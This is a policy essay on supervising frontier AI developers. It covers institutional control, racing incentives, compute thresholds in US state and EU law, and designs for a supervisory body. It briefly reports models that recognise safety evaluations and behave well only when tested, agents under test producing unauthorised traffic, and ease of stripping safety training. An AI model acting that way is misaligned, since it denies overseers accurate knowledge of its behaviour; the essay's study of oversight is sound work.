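# Supervising Frontier AI Developers as a Complement to Technical Alignment

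## What supervision adds to technical alignment

Supervision of frontier AI developers is continuing oversight of companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached. Supervisors work outside the development team, in government or an independent body, and have the power to obtain non-public information and the discretion to act on it. The case for supervision rests on harms that could spread well beyond these companies and their customers. These harms range from misuse of a model to loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

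Developers try to prevent loss of control through technical alignment, which is research and engineering meant to make a model's behaviour match what they intend. In one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they preferred. In another, Constitutional AI, the developer uses written principles to generate the training feedback. Developers then run evaluations to test what a model can do or tends to do. They may also invite an audit, in which outsiders check whether the company's claims are true and whether it follows its own rules. A supervisor keeps watching the company between these checks and can make it change course.

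The same literature also uses "supervision" in a second sense. Manheim and Homewood (2025) use it for human oversight and control of AI systems themselves, as when an office worker approves the steps of an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with little direction. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe how people who must approve prompt after prompt stop paying attention, and how long use of automation weakens the skills they would need to step in. Supervising a company is a different job, but an official who only approves whatever the company sends would have much the same problems.

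### Whether a system can be stopped, and who decides

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control from institutional control. Technical control concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that those technical means should be used.

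Engineers can establish that a switch reliably halts a training run, but the switch is useless if the person who controls it never learns that a safety test failed. An outside evaluator may know about the failure but have no authority to use the switch. A manager may have both the knowledge and the authority, but also a bonus that depends on shipping the model. The decision can also come too late. In May 2026, OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic from agents under test, but the company did not grasp its wider significance until July.

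Timing matters most when a decision cannot be undone. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot take them back. For such decisions, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue, control exists only if someone can intervene before the point of no return. They also observe that different groups now hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. Companies build models and make the decisions, independent evaluators inspect and warn, and governments regulate only within their borders. Much of their case for particular remedies relies on analogies with banking, aviation and other older industries, and they concede that the governance theory they cite does not establish that the remedies will work. The distinction between the two kinds of control does not depend on those analogies.

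### The two powers of a supervisor

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines supervision as a combination of information-gathering power and discretionary authority, both drawn from bank supervision. Information-gathering power lets public servants see a company's private information without opening a formal investigation. They can read internal documents, observe meetings, interview employees at every level and ask for more when something looks odd. Discretionary authority lets them judge when and how to respond, with options ranging from informal guidance to delaying a product launch or formal enforcement. Officials need this authority to act on what they learn, and without inside information they will often use strong powers on the wrong problem.

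For AI, Wills would start with a law that forbids certain activities unless the developer submits to supervision. The main example is training a model with more computing power than a set threshold. Developers would first report regularly on their safety measures and test results. Supervisors could then ask about particular systems, including models that a company uses internally and has not announced. Early on, supervisors might do little more than share good safety practices among developers. If serious risks appeared, they could delay a deployment, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

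*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay that builds on Wills's work, explains that US Federal Reserve supervisors mainly check whether a bank has sound processes for finding and managing its risks, and leave responsibility for the risks with the bank. They examine the underlying data when a question is especially important or an answer looks inadequate. An AI supervisor could likewise start with a developer's procedures and try to repeat an evaluation if its result seemed surprising.

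Wills lists several drawbacks of giving supervisors discretion. Officials may decide arbitrarily or obstruct useful products, and companies may not know how to comply. Supervisors who hold company secrets become a target for hackers. Supervisors may also drift towards serving the firms they oversee, known as regulatory capture, which is a particular danger when those firms pay far better than the state. The full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore sets a demanding test. Governments should supervise only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, where the objective outweighs the risk of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could actually achieve it. Wills concludes that frontier AI meets these conditions. Whether supervision could achieve its objective depends partly on the state of alignment research.

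### What a working alignment method leaves open

Even if researchers find a method that reliably makes a model do what its developer intends, the discovery alone will not oblige any company to use it. The method may require more computing power, delay a release or make a product less attractive, and a company that skips it avoids these disadvantages. Voluntary agreements help only with the companies that join them. Even careful work can be undone later. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites evidence that people can remove the safety training from open-weight models, which anyone may download, with relative ease.

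Outsiders must also be able to tell whether a developer that claims to have aligned its model has done so. Großmann cites a 2026 result by Ayushi Agarwal that a finite number of observations cannot, in general, certify a property such as alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. That is a worst-case result, as Großmann acknowledges, and a narrow system with a narrow task may be quite checkable. Outsiders also lack access to the training records, failed tests and internal objections held inside the company. The public has few ways to check how models are vetted, either. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release, and that companies could choose whether to take part. A supervisor's information powers address the lack of access but not the mathematical limit.

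On the usual definition, an aligned model serves its developer's intentions, which can conflict with those of the developer's users, its government or people who never use the product. Großmann sees three problems in choosing a better target. People disagree about what it should be. Even after they choose one, it is hard to find out what humans want and what an action will cause. The target also moves, and AI systems may help to move it by changing their users' preferences. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling have proposed aligning AI with principles chosen through a fair process, which avoids having to find one correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible, but replies that somebody must then define the fair process.

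Supervision does not settle that dispute either, but under Wills's scheme the decision to deploy a risky model is no longer the company's alone, because an official with a public mandate can object. Since the job carries so much discretion, the official may not represent the public well.

### How competition works against caution

Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful, finishing their alignment work and testing before they move on, or fast, skipping much of it. The numbers are invented and represent how much each company values the outcome.

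| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 60, B gets 60 | A gets 20, B gets 80 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 80, B gets 20 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

If B is careful, A gets 60 by being careful and 80 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 20 by being careful and 40 by going fast. A gets 20 more by going fast whatever B does, and the table is symmetrical, so the same is true for B. Both therefore go fast and get 40 each, when both could have had 60. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless and both understand the table perfectly.

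A better alignment method changes the result only if it raises the payoff for being careful by more than 20 points. A promise to be careful doesn't change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 20 points for being fast would reverse both comparisons, provided someone could see who had been fast.

Developers have recognised the danger for years. In its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The main American response so far has been a one-page promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It sets out four layers of safety checks, including evaluators from outside the company and independent oversight at board level. President Trump called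 it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The economist Li Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's formal model, presented in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the accord's audits can lower risk by raising safety effort, but they do not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

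The two-by-two table includes only the two companies' gains and losses. It omits the people a disaster would hurt and the customers who would benefit from having better models sooner. Each company chooses once between two speeds, with no chance to react. The table also does not explicitly include a disaster, although a large enough one would ruin the winner too.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, put the reactions and the shared disaster back in. In their model each of two firms adjusts its speed continuously, while a safety threshold, which stands for the progress of alignment research or of institutions, rises at a fixed rate *g* (as a fraction of top speed). Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.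 What the firms do depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarises how dangerous racing is:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), two firms that start level at the safety threshold cannot sustain restraint.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and restraint are both stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, all-out racing is no longer stable.

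With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the prisoner's dilemma is only one possible case. When the hazard falls between them, both firms may want to hold back but lack confidence in each other, and secrecy damages that confidence. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if firms can hide new capabilities until deployment and the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, firms keep holding back only if the delay is short enough. A supervisor who can see unreleased models could shorten the delay, but only by telling the rival something or by acting on the information directly.

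Gan's model allows more than two companies and estimates the size of the effects. Three laboratories decide how much of their computing power to spend on capability research, and each bears only part of the extra danger that its speed creates. If they race, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on the share of computing power spent on research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 per cent. If every laboratory instead raises safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power but keeps racing, the chance falls only to 53.6 per cent. One laboratory slowing down alone achieves far less than the common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

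The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a hypothetical example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories race. The model therefore shows that extra safety research might achieve little if real companies are in such a race, but it cannot show that they are.

Evidence on how people behave in a race is limited but points the same way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired participants chose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately but added to the player's own risk of a setback. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent nor participants' general taste for risk made a significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe move. Across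 2,888 choices by 338 people, the best predictor was whether the opponent had just played unsafe, and players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These patterns come from exploratory analysis, after the preregistered hypotheses failed. The players were not running AI companies, and a setback affected only the player who had taken the risk. Still, the result suggests that warning a developer about danger may do less to discourage unsafe choices than assuring it that its rivals are being careful.

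### What supervisors need from alignment research

Institutional control depends on technical control, because even an official with every legal power needs the tools that alignment and evaluation researchers produce to find out how a model behaves. Nuclear regulators can ask for a reactor's core damage frequency, and bank supervisors have Value at Risk, a standard estimate of possible losses. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* notes that frontier AI has no agreed measure of a model's safety, and treats this as a reason to prefer flexible supervision to fixed rules. That is sensible, but flexible supervisors would still lack such a measure.

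The existing tests are also weakened by models learning to distinguish safety evaluations from real use, as Fattahi (2026) records in a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, a supervisor learns little about how it will behave with customers. Großmann cites a related experiment in which models trained on texts describing evaluation procedures then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that familiarity with tests can inflate the scores.

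Supervisors face the same limit when they order a remedy. They can require a developer to adopt the best available safeguard, but not one that nobody has invented. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* includes the report's finding that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely. An order to make a model perfectly reliable would therefore amount to a ban. The tools themselves are still research problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists system evaluations and the assessment of loss-of-control risk among the remaining work.

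Governments seem to be building institutions faster than the tools those institutions need. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares countries' readiness on six dimensions. It finds the most progress in institutions and organisation, while technical safety and evaluation are relatively weak, as are verification and compliance. A country in that position can appoint a supervisor that has a good statute but little means of checking what companies tell it.

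Supervisors can also help researchers. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which is about making AI systems comply with law, gives the example of a rule requiring developers to disclose their written specifications for how their models should behave. Researchers could then design training methods that give stronger assurance that models will follow those specifications. Supervisors who visit several companies are also well placed to notice when one lacks a safeguard that works at another.

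### Two objections

One objection is that supervision is a stopgap that solving alignment would make unnecessary. This assumes that alignment is something researchers can finish, after which development can safely resume. Großmann finds the same assumption in a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants all AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved".

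If an alignment method were cheap, used by every developer and easy for outsiders to verify, frontier AI would probably fail Wills's test for supervision. A simple rule requiring the method, with occasional audits, would be enough, and giving officials broad discretion would be an unnecessary risk. But solving alignment would not by itself meet these three conditions, and competition makes at least the first two harder to meet.

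Some harms would remain even then. Großmann gives the example of a small hacking group facing unfamiliar software. An aligned model explains the system's architecture, interprets some logs and adapts some code. Each task is permissible, but together they make the attack feasible. Harms can also arise when models work in groups. In a study by Shen and colleagues that Großmann cites, organisations of several agents met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethical criteria, although developers had trained the underlying models to follow the same written principles. Großmann admits that no study of this kind shows the individual agents had been perfectly aligned. Many such harms also arise among users and institutions, where a supervisor of developers has limited reach.

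A supervisor can do more than watch while alignment remains unsolved. It can order a company to postpone a release, keep a model away from certain uses, hand over a test result or refrain from starting a training run. Following these orders doesn't require anyone to know how to align the model, only that the company still has the technical means to stop.

The benefit of delay is less certain and also depends on alignment research. In Gan's model, safety knowledge accumulates while capability research slows, and a year of safety work at the baseline rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Without that learning, slower development only prolongs people's exposure to a dangerous system. A supervisor who orders a pause therefore has reason to ask what the developer will learn about safety during it.

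The objection is strongest where tests cannot reveal the danger. A supervisor may then approve a harmful model in good faith, and the approval may lead others to trust the model more than they would have on the company's word alone. This risk is smaller if the supervisor publishes what the tests could not establish and can refuse approval for that reason, without having to prove that the model is dangerous.

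## Deciding which developers and models to supervise

Wills would set the threshold for supervision by training compute, the computing power used to train a model. Lawmakers could instead test what a model can do, look at a company's revenue or research spending, or let an official designate developers case by case.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, aiming for tests that are simple, that a developer can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. Developers can estimate training compute in advance because they have to reserve the chips, but outsiders often have to guess at it. Capability is closer to what a supervisor cares about, yet nobody can measure it reliably before the model exists. Revenue is easy to find in a company's accounts but only loosely related to danger. Designation can catch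 a developer that the other tests miss, though it leaves companies less sure whether they will be supervised.

### The current rules

California, New York and Illinois define frontier models and developers in almost the same way. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have the main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, while other frontier developers have lighter reporting duties.

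The version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* that the legislature first passed applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains. Lawmakers then replaced that test with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

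| | Models covered | Company test for the fullest duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million | January 2026 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Over 10²⁶ operations, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Revenue over $500 million | January 2027 |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Over 10²⁶ operations | Revenue over $500 million | January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 |
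| **EU AI Act** | Capabilities matching the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP; or designation | None | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

The European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as carrying "systemic risk", and places extra duties on its provider, if the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, has such capabilities. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, consolidated to July 2026, still contains that threshold.

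A provider can contest the presumption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the provider two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will meet the threshold, which may be before training starts. The provider may then argue that the model is less capable than frontier models, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while officials consider the case. It cannot rebut the presumption by arguing that its safeguards make a powerful model safe. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means.

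The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The state definitions include no such power, so in California a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is not a frontier model, regardless of its capabilities.

### Counting training compute

For a standard large language model, the Commission accepts a simple estimate:

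C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) that the model trains on. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to change the parameters. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, so for those P should count only the parameters active for each token.

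A model with 500 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens gives

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³) = 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is just under the American threshold of 10²⁶. Training the same model on 34 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold. Both totals are about ten times the European threshold.

A developer can also calculate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples used 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, the total is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At the same speed, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 56 million chip-hours, or 25,000 chips running for three months.

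The Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent. For the 500-billion-parameter model, that allows estimates from 6.9 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The whole range is well above the European threshold, but it includes values on both sides of the American one. The state definitions do not specify an estimation method or a margin of error.

### What the estimate misses

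The formula covers only training on a fixed body of text. Developers now follow this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever worked. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cited estimates that reinforcement learning took 10 to 20 per cent of a model's training compute, a share that many observers expected to grow. At 10 per cent, the total for the model above would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over the American threshold. All three states count reinforcement learning, so a developer that relied on the formula alone would wrongly conclude that the law did not apply.

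Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to count. Suppose the 500-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens for a student model with 100 billion parameters, which trains on 20 trillion tokens in all. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer must add the computation used to generate those tokens if they are not public, roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, but can leave out the 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the teacher. The student's total is then 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly over the European threshold and about an eighth of the American one, although the student may have acquired much of the teacher's skill. The state definitions mention neither generated data nor teacher models, so two states could count the same model differently.

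Neither law-making approach counts the computation used when a model runs. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, gave better answers when it had more time to reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the smaller o1-mini almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A company can also run hundreds of small models in parallel on one task. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a covered model might help to discover a more efficient design, and a successor built on that design might need far less training. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the successor is covered because its predecessor was.

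As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold also covers models that are no longer at the frontier. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful in 2026. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that opponents of the Illinois bill argued its definition could cover more companies than lawmakers intended. Supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, chose the 10²⁶ threshold as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4, and it never marked a known level of danger.

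Compute is still the best early warning available, because it can alert a supervisor before a model exists. But a compute threshold is a poor reason to ignore all developers and models below it.

### Using capability as the test

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for now, to be replaced with a capability test as testing improves. (FINRA is the American brokerage industry's self-regulator.) Ball and Ramakrishnan are more doubtful about a capability test. Dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and experts disagree about which ones matter. A company would also have a reason not to look for such abilities if finding one brought it under supervision. Much of a supervisor's early work is finding out what models can do, so a law that took effect only after clear evidence of danger would delay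 the work that might produce that evidence.

The European approach avoids part of this problem. A provider comes under the rules when its model crosses a compute threshold, and it can use evidence about the model's capability to get out. This gives the provider a reason to test the model and show officials the results, but also a reason to make the model look weak, so officials would need to check the results themselves. Officials can also use evidence of capability to designate a model that needed little compute.

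### Companies or models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would supervise companies rather than individual models. Their sample statute applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare frontier AI with banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drugs, by contrast, rarely become riskier after leaving the factory, so it makes sense to regulate them one by one.

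Some of the dangers they describe are not tied to a particular model. A spy may steal a valuable training method, an employee may sabotage a safety system, or managers may quietly remove an internal check. Models can also be more dangerous in combination, as when a highly capable agent that knows little about pathogens works with a weaker model that knows a lot about them. Under a company-based rule, regulators also do not have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

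The reply is that people are harmed by particular systems. EU law defines systemic risk by the capabilities of the most advanced models, and all three states define catastrophic risk by what a frontier model might do in a single incident. A company could spend a billion dollars and produce nothing alarming, while a much smaller one distils a dangerous model for a fraction of the money. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for such models. They are less worried that developers will split their spending among subsidiaries, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. The three states do the same for revenue by including affiliates.

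A law can cover a company because of one model and then supervise the whole company, which Ball and Ramakrishnan regard as a sensible intermediate step. The state laws partly do this by requiring a large developer's safety framework to also address security and internal governance. Their weakness is that they measure a developer's size by revenue, so a start-up with billions in investment and nothing to sell counts as small. A test based on research spending would cover it.

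### Small, open-weight and foreign developers

In all three states, a small firm that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations has at least the lighter duties, but one that reaches the frontier with less computing has none under these laws. The California Legislature noted in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that it might then need to legislate again. Thomas would include start-ups that train new models, partly so that they have a say in the rules, and argues that taking part would cost them very little compared with frontier-scale computing. That argument doesn't apply to a firm that reached the frontier without spending that much on computing. Designation works better for such firms, because an official can add one developer without lowering the threshold for everyone. Thomas would also allow designation, but mainly for newcomers that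 have clearly organized their business to evade the rules.

Publishing a model's weights does not change how much compute went into it, so the original developer stays covered. The EU exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if they carry systemic risk. Responsibility is less clear once somebody else modifies the model. Under a draft *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) in the Illinois General Assembly, the original developer would not have counted as the developer of a version modified by an unaffiliated person, and the modifier would have counted only if they met the definition themselves. The enacted definition omits this clause.

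Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the Commission's rule that someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Removing a model's safety training requires far less compute, so the rule will rarely apply to people who do it.

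All of these laws formally cover foreign developers. The EU's duties apply to anyone who places a model on its market, and a provider based outside the Union must first appoint a representative there. Crowell & Moring reads the state laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use. The laws are harder to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in the jurisdiction.

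Thomas would therefore put the burden on domestic businesses. Cloud hosts and resellers could offer a foreign model only after the regulator had certified it. For open-weight models, the supervisor could keep a register of versions tested at public expense. Businesses using those models would attest, under penalty, that they had not weakened the safeguards. This would work better for companies than for individuals, who can download a model and run it privately. Thomas accepts this gap because business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. However, private use may matter most for deliberate misuse by a small group.

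### Who should move the line

The EU lets the Commission change its compute threshold by delegated act, without passing a new law. In the American states, an agency recommends changes and the legislature decides. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by January 2027. New York's new AI office, within the Department of Financial Services, starts in 2028, and Illinois's emergency management agency starts in 2029. If the projections that Crowell & Moring cite are right, the number of covered models will have grown several times before Illinois officials make their first recommendations. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

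Thomas would have the government supervisor set the threshold for supervision, with the industry's self-regulatory body only advising. In that scheme the threshold determines both who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules, so established companies would gain from controlling it. They could set it low enough to burden a start-up, or high enough to deny a growing rival a vote. They could also favour a measure that puts their own next model below the threshold. Their advice is still useful because they usually learn first when a new training method has made the old measure misleading.

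A supervisor has its own interests and may want to widen its remit. The AI Act lets the Commission change the thresholds only as needed to keep them in line with the state of the art, and an American law that delegated this power could set the same limit. It could also require the supervisor to publish its reasons for each change and the number of developers the change would add or remove.

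## Choosing the supervisor and how it is paid

The main proposals for supervising frontier AI developers involve four kinds of supervisor: a government agency, a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), private bodies licensed by the government, and a body that developers create by contract among themselves. An SRO is an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision.

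| | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who pays | Who can dismiss the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government agency** | Congress, then the agency | Public servants | Taxpayers, or firms through compulsory fees | The president, who can remove the agency's head |
| **Supervised SRO** | The SRO, with the agency's approval | The SRO's staff, with the agency in reserve | Industry, through a compulsory levy or fees | The SRO's board |
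| **Licensed private bodies** | Each body, under its licence | The same body | Probably the developers that join | A developer, by leaving; the government, by revoking the licence |
| **Body created by contract** | The developers | The body, or auditors it certifies | Probably the developers | The developers, unless their contract prevents it |

The last column matters because a checker who can lose the job for finding a fault has a reason not to find it.

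### A government agency

Wills's scheme leaves supervision to public servants. Developers would have no vote on the rules and could not choose their inspectors. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, also relies on government. According to 凤凰网's *美国AI大佬白呼吁了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report in WIRED, the draft would let the Commerce Department place auditors inside AI companies and would authorise the government to stop work on a model that posed a catastrophic risk.

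An agency can be funded by taxes or by fees from the firms it supervises. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, charges them fees and so does not depend on a yearly vote in Congress. A similar arrangement worked badly at the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks. A US Senate investigation found in 2011 that a single bank, Washington Mutual, had supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the office's revenue. Lenders could also change supervisor by changing their charter, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did when it moved to the office in 2007. Washington Mutual collapsed the next year, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish the office. With perhaps a dozen frontier developers to supervise, an AI agency could easily get an even larger share of its revenue from one firm. Fee funding is safe only if firms can neither withhold the fees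 nor switch to another supervisor.

Hiring is harder because the ordinary federal pay scale stops at roughly $200,000 a year, while Thomas takes $1 million as the benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer. Congress could in theory let an agency pay that much, fund it through an industry levy and exempt it from slow rulemaking procedures, but Thomas argues that Congress has never given a direct regulator all of these advantages and has repeatedly given them to SROs. The law does let bank regulators set their own pay scales, but they pay far less than $1 million.

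### An SRO modelled on FINRA

The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. A firm must join FINRA to trade securities for the public. FINRA writes rules on matters from record-keeping to fraud, inspects its members, and can fine them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and must approve its substantial rule changes. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. A member can appeal a penalty within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

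In April, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposed that Congress adapt this model to frontier AI. Because every developer would have to join, none would lose customers by being the only one to follow the rules. Congress could also exempt the members' safety cooperation from antitrust law, which otherwise makes it risky for rivals to agree on when to release products. In June, Google published its own version, called a FARO.

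Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, followed on 14 July with a plan for a standards body that industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. As Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe the plan in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

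In Thomas's more detailed design, technical staff draft the rules with help from engineers on loan from the companies, and a separate enforcement staff audits developers. An SRO might write only the minimum its statute required, so the supervising agency could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. This would combine powers that two American agencies already have. The federal energy regulator can order the electricity industry's SRO to propose a standard, and the SEC can rewrite the rules of the SROs it supervises.

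The choice of supervising agency is difficult. The SEC has the most experience with SROs but cannot evaluate a model for biological or cyber threats and lacks the staff and facilities for classified work. Thomas first favoured a new agency, but by July preferred to build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CAISI has the relevant expertise, but the Commerce Department traditionally promotes the industries an AI supervisor would have to restrain.

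### Licensed private bodies and contracts

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes letting several private bodies compete to supervise developers. A government commission would license each body, which would publish safety standards and audit the developers that chose to join. In return, a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It could lose that protection by breaking the body's rules, and the commission could revoke the licence of a body that overlooked violations. California's SB 813, a bill pending in April, would similarly license "independent verification organizations".

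Under this design, no single body's mistakes would bind the whole industry, and regulators could compare different methods. But developers could choose the most lenient body. The scheme is meant to discourage this by removing legal protection from all of a body's members if it loses its licence, which gives each developer a reason to join a strict one. Thomas objects that the scheme also allows specialised bodies with only a few members, where this peer pressure would be weak. A developer could also decline to join any body and face lawsuits without the legal protection. Its losses would be limited even in the worst case, because a company cannot pay damages greater than its assets.

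Developers can also set up a body without a government licence. Each would sign a contract to pay dues, submit its models and accept a penalty for breaking the common rules. A court could enforce the contract against those who had signed, but nobody could force a rival to sign. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates risk management, already includes every major American developer except xAI, but it has no legal power over its members. Thomas suggests that, before Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement that gives participants immunity from antitrust liability. Federal departments could then limit their AI purchases to developers that complied.

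### How the FINRA-style plan stalled

By July 2026 developers had a practical reason to want a regular procedure. The previous month, US export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the interventions excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. By mid-July the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but it was still unclear who would pay for the regulator or what it would test.

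Officials circulated a draft executive order, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In August David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, separately called the president to object. 凤凰网 reports that the proposal then stalled. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* describes another option, a voluntary scheme like the film industry's age ratings, so industry would have run the system under either option.

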